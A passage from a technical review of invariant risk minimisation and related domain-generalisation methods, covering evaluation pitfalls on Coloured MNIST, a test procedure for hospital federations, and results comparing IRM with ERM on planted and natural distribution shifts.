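Even an untouched test environment can give a false ranking. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained several variants of IRM on Coloured MNIST and tested each in 19 environments, where colour was wrong between 5% and 95% of the time. In the usual test environment, where colour is wrong 90% of the time, the variant based on a game between environments came first, followed by Fishr, which penalises differences in gradients, and IRMv1 came last. The order was reversed where colour was wrong less than 40% of the time.

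This happens because a fixed model's accuracy on Coloured MNIST is a straight-line function of the colour's error rate $\beta$:

$$A(\beta) = (1 - \beta)A_{match} + \beta A_{conflict}$$

Here $A_{match}$ is the accuracy on images whose colour matches the label, and $A_{conflict}$ is the accuracy on the others. If a model has learned to associate each colour with the opposite label, as the federated games probably did, its line rises, and it scores higher on a single test at 90% because it overcorrects.

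Zhang and colleagues therefore report two numbers, the average accuracy over the 19 environments and the gap between the best and the worst. ERM averaged 49.2% with a gap of 90.7 points. A rule that uses only colour would average 50% with a gap of 90 points. The table gives the results of three IRM methods with batches of all 50,000 training images, as in the 2019 experiment, and with batches of 1,024.

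| Method | Average, full batch | Gap, full batch | Average, small batch | Gap, small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1 | 3.4 | 68.3 | 2.0 |
| Game between environments | 65.7 | 8.8 | 67.7 | 1.7 |
| Risk extrapolation | 67.4 | 3.8 | 68.4 | 1.7 |

Small batches improved all seven variants in the study. Average scores ranged from 65.4% to 67.9% with full batches and from 67.7% to 68.8% with small ones, so some earlier differences between methods probably reflected how well each worked with large batches. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the randomness of small batches, which helps training leave poor local solutions. Three techniques designed for large-batch training helped less than making the batches smaller.

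Nearly all the methods also lost accuracy when the hidden layer had more than the 390 units used in the 2019 network, so a federation that moves to a larger model should repeat the search for $\lambda$.

### A test procedure for a federation

The following procedure keeps the choice of model separate from the final test.

1. **Divide the clients, not just their examples.** Some clients train the model, others select it, and a third group stays untouched until the end. If there are too few hospitals for three groups, each can take a turn as the test client, with another turn-taking loop among the remaining hospitals for selection. Held-out clients can score the models on their own machines and return only the results.
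2. **Check that there is a gap to close.** Bai and colleagues divide the accuracy of an ERM model trained without the test environment by that of one trained with some of its data, and test both on the rest. A ratio close to 1 means that the new environment causes little difficulty. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, the ratio was 1, so an invariance method had nothing to gain there. This check uses labels from the held-out environment, so it should use a selection client.
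3. **Tune ERM just as carefully.** Both methods should have the same pretrained network, the same number of random settings and rounds, and the same rule for stopping. The batch size and the number of local steps belong in both searches. If IRM has two extra settings, ERM can use the spare trials to explore its own more thoroughly.
4. **Select on the held-out clients.** Bai and colleagues also use held-out environments to decide at which round to stop, which matters because a model's reliance on spurious features changes during training.
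5. **Report the mean and the worst client, with both accuracy and loss.** A mean can hide a hospital where the model fails.
6. **Reverse the spurious relation.** If the clients record the suspected shortcut, such as the type of X-ray machine, they can score the images where it agrees with the diagnosis separately from those where it conflicts.

The last step does not require a hospital where the relation is reversed. If a model is right on 92% of the images where the machine type agrees with the diagnosis and on 55% of those where it conflicts, the formula for $A(\beta)$ gives an accuracy of 88.3% at a hospital with 10% conflicts and 58.7% at one with 90%. This calculation holds as long as the images within each group are similar across hospitals. Results for healthy and ill patients should also be kept separate, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they did in the task with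 actors' names.

The worst client's score can be low by chance. If 20 hospitals each test a model on 100 images, and its true accuracy is 80% everywhere, the lowest of the 20 scores will still be about 72% or 73% on average. A score below that is a reason to look for a real difference between hospitals.

If the shortcut is unknown, the clients can test IRM by adding one to their data. They add a small mark to their images, correlate it with the label to a different degree at each client, and reverse the correlation in the test data. If IRM cannot stop the model from relying on a mark designed to meet IRM's conditions, it is unlikely to do so for an unknown shortcut.

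### Results on constructed shifts

IRM performs best on tasks where the researchers plant the shortcut themselves. Grunenwald and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut in three text datasets. For shortcuts generated by the label, they inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the", and the word they chose usually matched the label. For confounding, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. For selection bias, they created the shortcut only by choosing which examples to include, so that, for instance, helpful book reviews were mostly positive and unhelpful ones mostly negative.

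The strength of the shortcut differed between the two training environments, and its relation to the label reversed at test. IRM often helped even when the difference between environments was small, and its accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first for ERM and then for IRM.

| Shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of films |
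|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the label | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM gained between 7 and 58 percentage points. The results for confounding are less secure than they look, because in the paper's separate search over $\lambda$, ERM was more accurate than IRM for every dataset, noise level and penalty weight. The text states that IRM always did better, and the paper does not explain the contradiction.

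In the same search, the gain from IRM depended strongly on label noise. On the news articles with inserted words, ERM reached 80.7% without label noise, while IRM with $\lambda = 100$ reached only 73.3%. When 20% of the labels were wrong, ERM fell to 41.0% and IRM rose to 80.2%. This fits the condition that the inputs must not fully determine the label.

Qiao and Low explain why noise favours shortcuts in a large model that fits all its training data. Let a shortcut agree with the true label in a proportion $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, and let a proportion $\eta$ of the labels be wrong. A model that uses invariant features must memorise only the wrong labels. A model that uses the shortcut must memorise more, and the expected number of extra examples is

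$$n(1 - \gamma)(1 - 2\eta)$$

With 1,000 examples and a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, the shortcut model must memorise ten extra examples without noise and five with 25% noise. Under their theorem, if the shortcut's simplicity reduces the weights by more than this extra memorisation increases them, the shortcut model has the smaller weights overall, so training tends to find it. More data increases the extra memorisation, which is why collecting more examples can help ERM too.

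In another test, Grunenwald and colleagues predicted people's professions from real biographies, using a shortcut that was partly natural and partly planted. Gender was already associated with profession in the data, but the researchers resampled the biographies to set the strength of this association at 99% and 80% in training and to reverse it completely at test. They also changed a quarter of the training labels. Over ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions (43.9 points) than for dissimilar ones (26.9 points), whose biographies contain plenty of other clues. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached only 47.1%, which is below chance.

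These results are encouraging for IRM with a pretrained model, but the researchers trained only one linear layer on top of it. That keeps the comparison fair and close to the linear theory. It also keeps the model's representation fixed, so the results may not carry over to language models when all their parameters are trained.

### Results on natural shifts

IRM's advantage over ERM mostly disappears when the environments are real sources of data and nobody has planted a shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a set of image recognition tasks and common tuning rules, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They found that ERM with good data augmentation did as well as the specialised methods. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion for IRM using WILDS, a collection of real distribution shifts. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) studied natural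 language inference and found little benefit when the environments were natural genres of text, but more when they built the environments to differ in a known bias.

Later studies have repeated the contrast within a single set of experiments. Zhang and colleagues used the same type of network for five tasks. In the first two, they planted the cue, a colour or a handwritten digit next to the object. In the third, they linked smiles to hair colour by choosing which celebrity photographs to include. The other two tasks, VLCS and PACS, have natural environments. The last column shows BLOC-IRM, their own variant, which averages a classifier from each environment and penalises the average if it is not optimal everywhere. Figures are average test accuracies in per cent.

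| Task | ERM | IRMv1 | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | 41.1 | 64.4 | 66.0 |
| Objects with digits | 40.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 |
| Smiles and hair colour | 72.4 | 72.5 | 73.4 |
| VLCS | 63.2 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| PACS | 70.0 | 68.9 | 70.3 |

IRMv1 gained more than 20 points on the first two tasks, made no difference on the third, and was slightly worse than ERM on the last two. BLOC-IRM beat ERM on VLCS and PACS by only 0.4 points, about as much as results varied between runs.

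Qiao and Low reached a similar result with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Their tasks included telling water birds from land birds in composite images with misleading backgrounds, and recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where few of the blond people are men. They measured accuracy on the group where the network did worst, such as blond men. They treated each group as an environment in one version, and in the other they used two environments with slightly different mixtures of the groups.

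| Task and environments | ERM | IRM | ERM, 10% label noise | IRM, 10% label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, separate groups | 86.7 | 87.0 | 61.4 | 58.8 |
| Birds, mixtures | 81.5 | 78.5 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| Hair, separate groups | 88.1 | 88.0 | 63.1 | 59.3 |
| Hair, mixtures | 71.7 | 75.4 | 65.4 | 62.4 |

IRM's only sizeable lead was 4.3 points, on the hair-colour mixtures without noise. It was behind on all four tasks with label noise, the condition where its advantage on Coloured MNIST was greatest. IRM also rarely matched ERM on datasets with natural environments. For example, on PACS with 25% label noise, ERM reached 74.5% and IRM 71.0%.

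Results from the federated benchmark by Bai and colleagues are consistent with this. IRM beat ordinary training only on the celebrity photographs and the online comments, and other methods beat it by more on both tasks. When the clients had very different mixtures of environments, IRM reached 74% on the celebrity photographs, while a method that aligns feature correlations reached 78%. On the online comments, IRM reached 53% and a method that matches feature distributions reached 61%.

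Gradient-masked averaging, which gives less weight to updates on which clients disagree, did worse than ordinary training on five of the six main tasks. On PACS its accuracy was 72% to 75%, compared with 95% or 96% for ordinary training. In a further test, accuracy fell from 90% to as low as 10% as the number of clients rose from 1 to 200, so a method that works with five clients needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it with a hundred.

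### Recent federated comparisons

Papers proposing new federated methods do not always compare them with IRM or its relatives. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FedRD*, compared their method with FedIIR, which aligns the clients' classifier gradients, but not with IRM. Their method gives more weight to rare classes and adjusts how much each client's model counts in the average. They tested on four image datasets with natural shifts, holding out one environment at a time. Some of the paper's averages do not match the results they summarise, so the table gives means recalculated from the individual environments.

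| Dataset | FedAvg | FedIIR | FedRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 61.5 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| VLCS | 58.6 | 64.7 | 66.4 |
| OfficeHome | 44.4 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Mini-DomainNet | 43.2 | 46.8 | 47.7 |

FedIIR beat FedAvg on every dataset and came close to FedRD, but its lead over FedAvg on PACS depends on how many times per round FedAvg's models went through their local data. The comparison used five passes, which gave FedIIR a lead of 7.7 points. With one pass, FedAvg reached 66.9%, which reduces the lead to 2.3 points. The five-pass result may be an error, because its accuracy on sketches was 54.8%, compared with 71.4% for one pass and 68.2% for ten.

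In *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion*, Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues (2025) use synthetic features to help make clients' internal features more alike, and give more weight to the parameters that most affect each client's predictions. They test this method on an entire unseen client and select models on validation data from the participating clients, so the test client does not affect the selection. They do not compare the method with IRM or FedIIR.

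It reached 88.2% on PACS, compared with 82.3% for FedAvg. But when the researchers removed both new components, leaving ordinary local training and plain averaging, the system still reached 86.8%. About three quarters of the apparent gain therefore came from other differences in the training set-up. They also reran a competing method with its published code and obtained 80.7% on PACS, although the original paper reported 87.9%. These differences are larger than most of the gains claimed for invariance methods on natural data.

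### Do the benchmarks contain the problem?

IRM's defenders can reply that a method for removing unstable shortcuts cannot help where there are few of them. Qiao and Low give several reasons why ordinary benchmarks may have few. In their mixtures of bird and hair-colour groups, the strength of the shortcut differed by less than two percentage points between training environments, compared with ten in Coloured MNIST. In the two-bit model, a difference of two points raises the smallest useful $\lambda$ from about 40 to 1,000, and each client would need roughly 1,500 examples for any value to work.

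A spurious feature may also be harder to learn than the invariant one. Colour is much easier to recognise than the shape of a digit, but a person's gender may be harder to recognise than blond hair. Pretrained networks already have good features and need fewer training steps, which leaves less time for memorising. If each environment has its own shortcut, learning all of them may be harder than learning the one relation that works everywhere. Qiao and Low suggest that data from more environments could therefore push even ERM towards invariant features.

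These arguments explain why IRM rarely beats ERM on natural data, but not why it is sometimes clearly worse, as on PACS and the camera-trap images in the federated benchmark. In those cases the penalty itself does harm, either because it makes optimisation difficult or because it removes useful features that vary between environments. The X-ray studies also show that hospital data can contain strong natural shortcuts. Before tuning a penalty, a hospital network can measure how strong its own shortcuts are, and how much they vary between sites, by scoring an ERM model separately on images where a suspected shortcut agrees with the diagnosis and on images where it conflicts.
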